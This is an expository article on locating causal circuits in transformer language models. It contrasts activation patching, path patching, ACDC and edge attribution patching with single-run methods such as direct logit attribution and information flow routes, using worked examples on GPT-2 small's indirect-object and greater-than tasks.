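# Contrastive and exhaustive methods for locating causal circuits in transformer models

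## Contributing to a prediction and making the difference

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's output by finding the part of the network that produces it. A circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of components and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Methods for locating circuits fall into two families. Contrastive methods compare the prompt under study (the clean prompt) with an altered one (the contrast prompt) and score components by what changes between the two. Exhaustive methods use no contrast prompt and score every component by its contribution to a single prediction. The two can return different circuits for the same model and sentence without either being wrong, because of how a transformer builds up its answer.

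### Predictions as sums

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components.

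Each component computes an output vector and adds it to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the architecture this way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector. Whatever a head adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

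After the last layer, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary from the residual stream at the final position. That score is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each logit is a dot product between the final vector and a fixed vector for the token in question, its unembedding vector. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum as well, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out component by component. In simplified notation:

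$$\text{logit}(w) = e \cdot u_w + \sum_c o_c \cdot u_w$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the last token, $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position, and $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$. The dot product $o_c \cdot u_w$ is the component's direct contribution to the score of $w$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's contribution to this sum by the prompt position the information came from.

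Models such as GPT-2 apply layer normalisation before the final step, which rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself. The formula's one approximation is to treat this scale as a constant, since otherwise the logit would not split cleanly into parts. The scale can differ between prompts, so comparing contributions across prompts introduces some distortion.

A logit alone has no fixed meaning, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often choose a foil, a wrong answer to compare with the correct one, and study the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the foil's. A logit difference of $d$ makes the correct token $e^d$ times as probable as the foil (with $e$ now the mathematical constant). A component contributes $o_c \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{foil}})$ to this difference, which is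 positive when the component raises the correct token's logit relative to the foil's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the logit difference a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add a fixed amount to it, whereas the component's effect on a probability depends on what the probability was before. In their example, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

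### The two running examples

Two tasks on GPT-2 small have served as test cases for both families. One is indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next token is "Mary" and the foil is "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, partly because a short procedure solves it: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Their contrast prompts keep the sentence frame but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", so that no single answer stands out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses IOI because a one-token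 answer is easy to score and the template varies along controlled dimensions.

The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a correct continuation. GPT-2 splits such years into two tokens, "17" and "32", so the answer is again a single token. The contrast prompt changes the start year to 1701. A component that normally boosts years above 32 then boosts all years above 01, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. There are dozens of right answers and dozens of wrong ones, with no obvious foil, so Hanna and colleagues use a probability difference, the total probability of the years after the start year minus the total for the rest. GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on this measure. Contributions do not add up neatly on a probability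 scale, but the same questions apply to them.

### The model as a graph

Direct contributions cover only the last step of the computation. In the IOI sentence, some component has to detect that "John" occurs twice, and it may do so at the position of the second "John". From there it can affect the final logits only through later components that take its output as part of their input, because the model computes those logits at the last position.

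To track such dependence, researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and each edge carries one component's output into another's input. Because of the residual stream, a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge into it. The full graph connects each component to many later ones, and a circuit keeps a small subset of these nodes and edges. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) instead treat the state of the residual stream at each token as a node and the heads and MLPs as edges.

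### Two questions about one prediction

Given a prompt and the model's output, a researcher can ask either of two things:

- Which components contributed to this output?
- Which components account for the difference between this output and the output on a contrast prompt?

Ferrando and Voita compare their method, which traces information back from one prediction in a single run, with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. They write that their method "finds all the components that contributed to the prediction", while patching identifies "what is important for the original task but not the contrastive baseline".

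Let $a_c(p)$ be the amount that component $c$ adds directly to the logit difference on prompt $p$. The exhaustive score is $a_c(\text{clean})$, and these scores sum to the logit difference on the clean prompt (counting the embedding as a component). The contrastive effect is $a_c(\text{clean}) - a_c(\text{contrast})$, and these effects sum to the gap between the two prompts' logit differences. A component that adds the same amount on both prompts has a contrastive effect of zero, however large that amount is. In practice, methods in both families also follow edges back to components with no direct contribution, so their scores are not guaranteed to sum to these totals.

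### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, three heads alone determine whether the prediction is "Mary" or "John". The order head favours whichever name comes first in the sentence. The repetition head counts against whichever name occurs twice. The giver head slightly favours Mary when John is the giver and has no effect otherwise. The clean prompt is the IOI sentence, and the contrast prompt changes only the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". For both prompts, the logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

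| Component | On clean prompt | Share of clean total | On contrast prompt | Contrastive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order head | 4 | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| Repetition head | 3 | 37.5% | −3 | 6 |
| Giver head | 1 | 12.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Logit difference | 8 | 100% | 1 | 7 |

The order head ranks first in exhaustive accounting, with half of the total, but contrastive accounting assigns it zero because Mary is the first name in both sentences and the head adds 4 both times. The repetition head accounts for 6 points of the 7-point gap between the sentences, twice its contribution in the clean run, because it switches from favouring Mary to favouring John. Activation patching gives the same figures here. Putting the repetition head's contrast value into the clean run lowers the total from 8 to 2, while the same operation on the order head leaves it at 8.

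This model also gets the contrast prompt wrong, favouring Mary by a logit difference of 1 when the correct answer is John. The order head causes the error, since without its 4 points the difference would be −3, which favours John. Its contrastive effect is still zero, because it also adds 4 points towards Mary on the prompt where Mary is correct.

Suppose the clean prompt stays the same but the contrast becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which reverses the order of the two names. Mary is still the correct answer. The order head contributes −4, because John comes first, while the repetition and giver heads contribute 3 and 1 as before. The total is 0, and the effects are 8, 0 and 0 out of 8. The order head now accounts for the whole difference, whereas it accounted for none of it under the previous contrast. The exhaustive shares are still 50%, 37.5% and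 12.5%, because the clean run has not changed.

If the contrast prompt were instead about Alice, Bob and Charlie, all three heads in this toy model would add nothing to the choice between Mary and John on that prompt. Their effects would then be 4, 3 and 1, the same as their exhaustive scores. An exhaustive score is in this sense a contrastive effect measured from a baseline, or reference value, of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise list changing all the names as the way to find and confirm all the components relevant to IOI, and narrower changes as the way to trace single properties.

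How much the circuit shifts in a real model varies. *CircuitSteer* (2026) changed only the set of contrast prompts for the model Gemma-2-2B, and on one task the overlap in edges fell as low as 0.07, where 1 means identical circuits. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found more stability in a protein language model, where different contrasts recovered a shared core mechanism and mainly changed the size of the circuit. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) treat the contrast prompt as a large part of the definition of the task. They point out that if the contrast prompt replaces one of the original names with a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is not the same as producing the indirect object.

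Using a foil also creates a contrast, but between answers rather than prompts. Suppose a fourth head in the toy model raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 5 points each because a name should come next. The difference between the two logits stays the same, so even an exhaustive breakdown of that difference would miss the head. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an advantage when studying how the model chooses between the two names. To find the name-predicting head, a researcher has to break down a quantity that doesn't involve a foil, such as Mary's logit alone or, as in Ferrando and Voita's method, the final state of the residual stream.

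### Reasons to want either answer

Much of what a model does on one sentence it also does on thousands of others, and a contrast between two prompts holds that shared part fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda give the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden, but not those that detect a political leader or indicate that a country's name should follow. This is the right selection for studying how the model tells the two people apart, but it requires a suitable second prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that several current algorithms need one for every clean prompt, and for IOI it constructs them by replacing the second "John" with a new name.

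For other purposes, a reader also needs the shared components. They may want to know everything that one answer depended on, or the sentence they are studying may have no natural counterpart to contrast it with. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt using a single run and no contrast prompt, which lets them compare the circuits behind different wordings and languages.

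Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, asks whether a circuit should contain only components that measurably change the output, or also some that shape only intermediate steps. He recommends including some of the second kind for understanding how a model will generalise, but thinks the first kind may be enough for editing or pruning it. This distinction differs from the one between exhaustive and contrastive methods, because an order head that adds 4 points on every prompt changes the output but cancels out in a contrast. Pruning it from the toy model would cut the clean logit difference from 8 to 4.

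An engineer could start from either list to repair the toy model's mistake on "Mary gave a drink to". The contrastive effects point to the repetition head, and doubling its strength would change the logit difference on that prompt from 1 to −2, which favours John. A breakdown of that prompt alone points to the order head, and halving its strength would change the difference to −1. With either repair, the model would still answer the clean prompt correctly.

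## Contrastive methods: replacing activations with those from a second prompt

The toy model's three heads each added a known amount to the logit difference, so subtraction was enough to compare two prompts. In a real transformer, many components affect the output only through later ones. Contrastive methods measure these indirect effects by overwriting some of the model's activations on one prompt with those from another and recording how the output changes.

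### Activation patching

A component's activation is the vector it outputs while the model processes a prompt. Take the IOI sentence as the clean prompt and the version with Mary as the giver as the contrast prompt. The two have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and cache (save) every component's activation.
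2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the cached one. All later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the logit differences from steps 2 and 3.

A full sweep repeats steps 3 and 4 for every component. Let $z_c$ be the activation of component $c$ on the clean prompt, $z'_c$ its activation on the contrast prompt, and $M$ the metric, here the logit difference. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of the patch as

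$$I(c) = M(\text{clean} \mid z_c \leftarrow z'_c) - M(\text{clean})$$

where the arrow stands for the replacement in step 3. Because later components recompute, $I(c)$ covers everything the component does, directly or through others.

Metrics differ in range from task to task, so researchers often rescale the result. If $b$ is the metric on the clean prompt, $b'$ the metric on the contrast prompt and $m$ the metric in the patched run, the normalised recovery score is

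$$r = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A score of 1 means the patched run performs like the clean run, and 0 means it performs like the contrast run. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this scale for whole circuits, but it also applies to a single patch. Their IOI contrast prompts replace the second "John" with a third name, and GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.80 on the clean prompts and 0.03 on the contrast prompts. A patch that brings the clean run down to 1.9 would score about 0.5. On the greater-than task, where the averages are 0.81 and −0.46, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability difference of about 0.18. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, for example when replacing a component that works against the right answer raises the score above 1.

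A patch can get a middling recovery score without carrying relevant information. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that some contrasts reverse the answer, so that the logit difference goes from $x$ to $-x$. Setting every logit to zero then gives a difference of 0 and a recovery score of 0.5, even though it only destroys the output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the individual answers as well as their difference.

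### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, which puts contrast activations into the clean run, is called noising. If replacing an activation breaks the clean behaviour, that activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts clean activations into the contrast run. If patching an activation restores the clean answer, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

Noising and denoising agree in the toy model because its heads act independently. Noising the repetition head lowers the logit difference by 6, and denoising it raises the difference by the same amount, from 1 to 7. When components depend on each other, the two methods can identify different components, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. Suppose a component C is active only when both A and B are. Noising either one switches C off, but denoising only one has no effect because the other still has its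 contrast value. If C instead needs only one of the two, noising A does nothing while B keeps C active, but denoising either one restores C. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like this second case.

Their other example is a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the contrast prompt, noising picks out both word embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring either word or the head alone leaves part of the neuron's input missing, while the neuron's clean activation already reflects everything earlier components computed on the clean prompt. A successful denoising patch can therefore identify one stage of a circuit and miss all the earlier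 ones.

Nanda nevertheless considers sufficiency the stronger evidence. Many kinds of damage can lower a model's performance, but switching its output to one particular answer requires specific information. In his IOI example, he uses two prompts that differ only in who the giver is, and denoises the entire residual stream at one position and layer at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the giver's name restore the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position without passing through the positions in between.

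### Path patching and the IOI circuit

Path patching can distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through another head, which ordinary patching cannot do. It changes a head's output only in the input to a chosen later component, called the receiver. Wang and colleagues developed the technique to find the IOI circuit. Their contrast prompts use three different new names, so they lack the repetition that identifies the answer in the original prompts.

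To test the route from a head $h$ to a receiver, they run the model on both prompts and cache the activations. They then run the clean prompt with $h$ set to its contrast value and every other head frozen at its clean value, and record what the receiver computes. Freezing the other heads blocks every indirect route through them, though MLPs along the way recompute. Finally, they run the clean prompt again with the receiver set to its recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference. They average the result over more than 200 prompt pairs. This is noising, since it puts contrast values into a clean run.

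The receiver is often only one of an attention head's inputs. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at one position and the key at an earlier one determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier position. The head then moves a mix of the values, weighted by attention, to the query's position. Changing a query or key alters how much the head attends to each position, while changing a value alters the information it moves.

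Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counted from zero), with the logits as the receiver, greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads, which the researchers called name mover heads, attend mostly to the correct name and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so these two heads normally work against the correct answer.

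They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers away from "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the second clause. The values of the S-inhibition heads depend on heads at the second "John" that detect the repetition. Some of these attend to the first "John". Others, the induction heads, attend to the token after it, using previous token heads that copy each token's identity one position forward.

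| Class | Heads | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy "John" to the position after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
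| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. It omits the MLPs because Wang and colleagues set out to explain the attention heads. Ablating any one MLP after the first had little effect on the task, but ablating all of them together changed the logit difference to −1.1, in favour of the wrong name. The 26 heads account for how information about the names moves between positions, but the task also depends on the later MLPs.

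*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) turned the technique into a general formalism. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the formalism covers any number of paths in any computational graph.

### Automating the search with ACDC

To trace a circuit in this way, a researcher has to choose each new receiver. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the full graph and works from the output towards the input, testing each edge once by replacing the activation passing along it with its contrast value. Edges already removed keep their contrast values.

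The test compares the model's full output distribution with that of the reduced graph, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This quantity is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far, and $\tau$ a threshold that the researcher sets. ACDC permanently removes edge $e$ if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

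ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the KL divergence from the original output by less than the threshold $\tau$, so a higher threshold removes more edges. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. Because KL divergence measures any change in the output, ACDC also finds components that work against the correct answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL divergence also tracks variation unrelated to the task.

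The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a removal. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough. ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the behaviour survives without it, and keeps the other, because removing both would break the behaviour. The order of testing therefore determines which of two equally good edges ends up in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

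### Edge attribution patching

Testing each component in a separate run becomes impractical in large models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the metric as linear in each activation near its current value.

Think of the metric as a function of one component's activation, with all other inputs as in the clean run. The gradient $\nabla_{z_c} M$ lists how fast the metric changes with each coordinate of $z_c$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

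$$M(z'_c) \approx M(z_c) + (z'_c - z_c) \cdot \nabla_{z_c} M$$

The last term is the estimated patching effect. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to calculate gradients during training, computes the gradients for all components in a single backward pass. Taking the gradient on the clean run, as here, approximates noising, whereas Nanda approximates denoising by taking it on the contrast run.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Take an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $v$. Because the input of $v$, written $x_v$, is a sum of upstream outputs, patching this one edge shifts $x_v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$ and leaves every other node's input from $u$ alone. The first-order estimate of the effect is

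$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} M$$

The gradient depends only on the downstream node, so all edges into $v$ share it, and one backward pass is enough for the whole graph. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of $s$ and keeps the top $k$.

As an example with two coordinates, let $z_u = (3, 1)$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u = (1, 1)$ on the contrast prompt, and the gradient at $v$ be $(0.5, 2)$. Then $z'_u - z_u = (-2, 0)$, and the score is $-2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 2 = -1$, so the patch should lower the logit difference by 1. The metric is four times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first, but the second coordinate has the same value on both prompts, so it adds nothing to the score.

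For an edge that leads directly to the logits, the gradient of the logit difference is $u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{foil}}$ if we hold the layer-normalisation scale fixed. The score is then the component's direct contribution on the contrast prompt minus its contribution on the clean prompt, which is the contrastive effect from the toy model with the sign reversed.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the change. Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on IOI and found a good match for most head outputs but a poor one for the first MLP and for the entire residual stream. Syed and colleagues tested edges in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation strings. EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large.

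More seriously for circuit discovery, the estimate can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues describe one cause, which is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the metric by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later components, for a true effect of 0.5. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at −4.95, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Their variant, AtP*, reduces the problem with additional backward passes, each of which blocks the gradient through one layer and so disturbs the cancellation.

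### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

The other failure that Kramár and colleagues describe comes from saturation. An attention weight close to 1 barely changes when its inputs change slightly, so its gradient is almost zero, even if the contrast prompt would reduce the weight to 0.

A hypothetical case shows how large the error can be. Let the metric be the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and let $z$ be 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the contrast prompt. The exact effect of the patch is −0.995. The gradient at $z = 6$ is about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as $-12 \times 0.0025$, or −0.03. The estimate is too small because attribution patching uses only the gradient at the clean value, where the curve is nearly flat, and misses the steep section halfway between the two prompts' values.

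Integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of a network's inputs, averages the gradient along the line from one value to the other. In the example, five evenly spaced points from the contrast value to the clean one (−3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6) have an average gradient of 0.082. Multiplying by −12 gives −0.98, close to the exact effect. With more points, the estimate converges on the exact effect, because integrating a function's rate of change gives its total change.

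Hanna and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas in EAP-IG. Interpolating each component's activation separately would require many runs, so they blend the prompts' input embeddings instead. If $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and contrast prompts and $m$ is the number of steps, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

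One run on each blend covers all the edges. But the sum is no longer guaranteed to converge to the exact effect of patching an edge, because the activations inside the model may not move in a straight line when the embeddings do. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps and found that three would have been enough on the tasks they checked.

The averaging also makes the KL divergence usable as a metric. On the clean run, the divergence between the model's output and itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and EAP scores every edge as zero. The blended inputs produce different outputs and therefore usable gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives another reason to use this metric: researchers often judge the finished circuit by it.

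EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than EAP on several tasks. Its scores correlated better with the exact patching effects, at above 0.8 on every task, and its ranking agreed better with the exact ranking among the top 50 or so edges. The small circuits that researchers want consist largely of these top edges. The improvement did not come from scores that were consistently closer to the exact effects, since Hanna and colleagues found that the approximation errors of both methods were far larger than the gap between them.

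### Number of passes

The methods differ most in how much compute they need. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if you count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. The figures below are the approximate number of passes needed to search the whole model for one pair of prompts, except for path patching, where the figure covers a single route.

| Method | Scores | Forward passes | Backward passes |
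|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 156 components | 158 | 0 |
| Activation patching | 32,491 edges | 32,493 | 0 |
| Path patching | One route | 4 | 0 |
| ACDC | 32,491 edges | 32,493 | 0 |
| Attribution patching or EAP | All components or edges | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | All edges | 6 | 5 |

Path patching needs two more forward passes for each additional route, since the cached activations can be reused. In EAP-IG, the last of the five blends is the clean prompt, so the only extra run is on the contrast prompt. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model.

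The approximate methods work well for selecting candidates to test with the exact ones. Kramár and colleagues rank components by the estimate and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly, which removes false positives. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. Two 2026 papers aim to refine the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds a second-order correction for the metric's curvature, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* examines whether errors measured on a few exact patches can be used to correct the remaining estimates. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, includes ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG among its stable methods.

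### What the comparison cancels

A component with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero under all of these methods. In activation and path patching, the replacement is identical to the original, so the patched run does not change. In EAP, $z'_u - z_u$ is the zero vector, so its product with any gradient is zero. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the same difference. Relevance patching, a newer method, also keeps this difference but replaces the gradient with a different backward signal, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

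ACDC gives the same result, but showing this takes an extra step because ACDC removes edges as it runs. It works backwards from the output, so when it tests an edge from $w$ to $v$, it has only removed edges into $v$ or later nodes, and the output of $w$ is still the clean one. If that output equals the contrast value, replacing it does not change the KL divergence, and ACDC removes the edge at any threshold above zero.

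Information in the model only moves forwards through the text, so activations before the first token that differs are the same on both prompts, and replacing them has no effect. If the contrast changes only the giver, everything the model computes over "When Mary and John went to the store," therefore scores zero, even though the model depends on that text for both names.

Nanda's edge-level results on IOI include an example of this. With a contrast that changes the giver, induction head 5.5 appeared to have no important inputs, because the previous token head that feeds it does the same thing on both prompts. Wang and colleagues, whose contrast prompts replace all the names, found two previous token heads and included them in the circuit. As with the toy model's order head, a component that scores zero may still be necessary. Its activations are the same on both prompts, so they remain in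 place during every patched run, and the measured effects of the other components depend on them.

For Nanda, this cancellation is the purpose of the method. A model uses many circuits on a single sentence. On an IOI prompt, some probably detect that the text is English, that a second clause has begun and that a name should come next, while others reflect that "John" is more common than "Mary". A list of everything active would mix these with the mechanism under study. If two prompts differ only in who gives the drink, most of the shared circuits behave the same way on both, so their effects cancel. The researcher can then study how the model picks the name without first working out how it recognises that a name is needed.

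Heimersheim and Nanda caution that a positive result identifies only activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and that it holds only for the kinds of prompts tested. In their example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates where it represents the language.

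Even for the property that differs between the prompts, a patch may show where information travels without showing how the model uses it. In Nanda's residual-stream experiment, the effect moves from the giver's name to the final position around layers 7 and 8. This fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, in which earlier heads detect the repetition and the S-inhibition heads pass the result on. Nanda notes that it would fit equally well if heads in those layers simply copied the giver's name to the end of the sentence and later heads ruled that name out.

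## Exhaustive methods: tracing all contributors in one run

An exhaustive method keeps the components that two prompts share, which cancel out when the prompts are compared. It runs the model once, saves the activations, and divides the sums from that run among the vectors that were added. Direct logit attribution divides only the final logit. Information flow routes and attribution graphs also divide earlier sums, so they can trace contributions back to the words of the prompt.

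### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores each component by its direct contribution to the answer's logit, $o_c \cdot u_w$, or to the logit difference if there is a foil. One forward pass is enough to score all 156 components of GPT-2 small.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, divide the logit further, by the words of the prompt. An attention block's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different positions, so its contribution to the logit can be split by position. In later layers, however, the vector at each position is a mixture of several words, so the word at that position should not be credited with the whole contribution. The researchers therefore estimate each word's share of the vector. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon"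 makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

Ferrando and colleagues compared the results with grammar. When GPT-2 small prefers "has" to "have", for example, the scores should attribute this to the singular subject. Their scores picked out the relevant word more reliably than methods based on gradients or on deleting words, and estimating the mixture helped most when that word was far from the verb. This tests whether the scores match grammar, though, and a model can get the verb right from another cue. They left out two sets of sentences because a quantifier such as "many" often provided such a cue.

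Direct logit attribution misses every indirect effect. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads write at the second "John" rather than at the last position, so they get no credit. The S-inhibition heads do write at the last position, but they boost "Mary" through the name movers, which get the credit. A list of the top-scoring heads would show which heads output the name but not how the model selects it.

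### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita use a graph whose nodes are states of the residual stream, one per token after each attention block and another after each MLP. Every state is a sum of vectors, and each vector arrives along an edge from an earlier state. They split these sums into their component vectors at every layer.

To get these vectors, the method splits the output of each attention head by position. At position $p$, head $h$ outputs

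$$\sum_{j \le p} \alpha^h_{p,j}\, f^h(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the state at position $j$, $\alpha^h_{p,j}$ is the attention weight the head gives to that position, and $f^h$ is a linear map built from the head's value and output matrices. The method treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, fixed at their values in this run. The IOI sentence has 14 tokens, so the 12 heads of one GPT-2 small layer add 168 vectors to the state at the last position. The state before the block is one more term in the sum. An MLP adds a single vector, because the method does not split it, and its share therefore tends to be large.

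The contribution of a vector $v_j$ to the sum $y$ depends on how close the two are:

$$\text{proximity}(v_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|v_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing by the total gives shares that sum to 1:

$$\text{importance}(v_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(v_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(v_k, y)}$$

Suppose three vectors, (3, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 2), flow into a state. Their sum is (4, 2), whose length by this measure is 6.

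| Vector | Distance to (4, 2) | Proximity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| (1, −1) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

The vector (1, −1) gets a score of zero, although it supplies a quarter of the sum's first coordinate, because it also lowers the second coordinate by 1 and the two effects cancel in the formula. Whether this matters depends on what later components read from the state. If this were the final state and the answer's unembedding vector were (1, 0), the logit would be 4, and direct logit attribution would give the three vectors scores of 3, 1 and 0. Information flow routes would drop the vector that contributes a quarter of the logit and keep (0, 2), which contributes nothing to the logit.

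With these shares, the search works from the output down:

1. Start at the final state for the last token.
2. Compute the share of every vector in that state's sum, and add together the shares of heads that connect the same two states.
3. Keep the edges whose share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, along with the states they come from.
4. Repeat for each newly added state until the search reaches the embeddings.

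In practice, Ferrando and Voita also remove individual head vectors below $\tau$ before adding up the shares, though this made no significant difference. Each share measures an edge's contribution only to the state it flows into, so an edge that supplies 30% of a state survives at $\tau = 0.04$, the value they use to draw the IOI graph, even if that state supplies only 5% of the next one.

This search takes 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on a single GPU. ACDC is slower mostly because it tests one edge at a time. Edge attribution patching, a contrastive method, also needs only a few passes, so exhaustive methods are not generally faster than contrastive ones. The search's more lasting advantage is that it needs no second prompt.

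### Heads that matter on ordinary text

On the IOI and greater-than tasks, the routes include most of the heads that patching had identified, along with heads that are active on almost any prompt. To study such general-purpose heads, Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on 1,000 sentences of web text.

Many layers had previous token heads, and almost all of these were by far the most important heads in their layer. A head counted as one if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence came from the token just before. The lower layers also had subword merging heads, which carry information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. Both kinds do routine work that a contrastive method would tend to cancel out.

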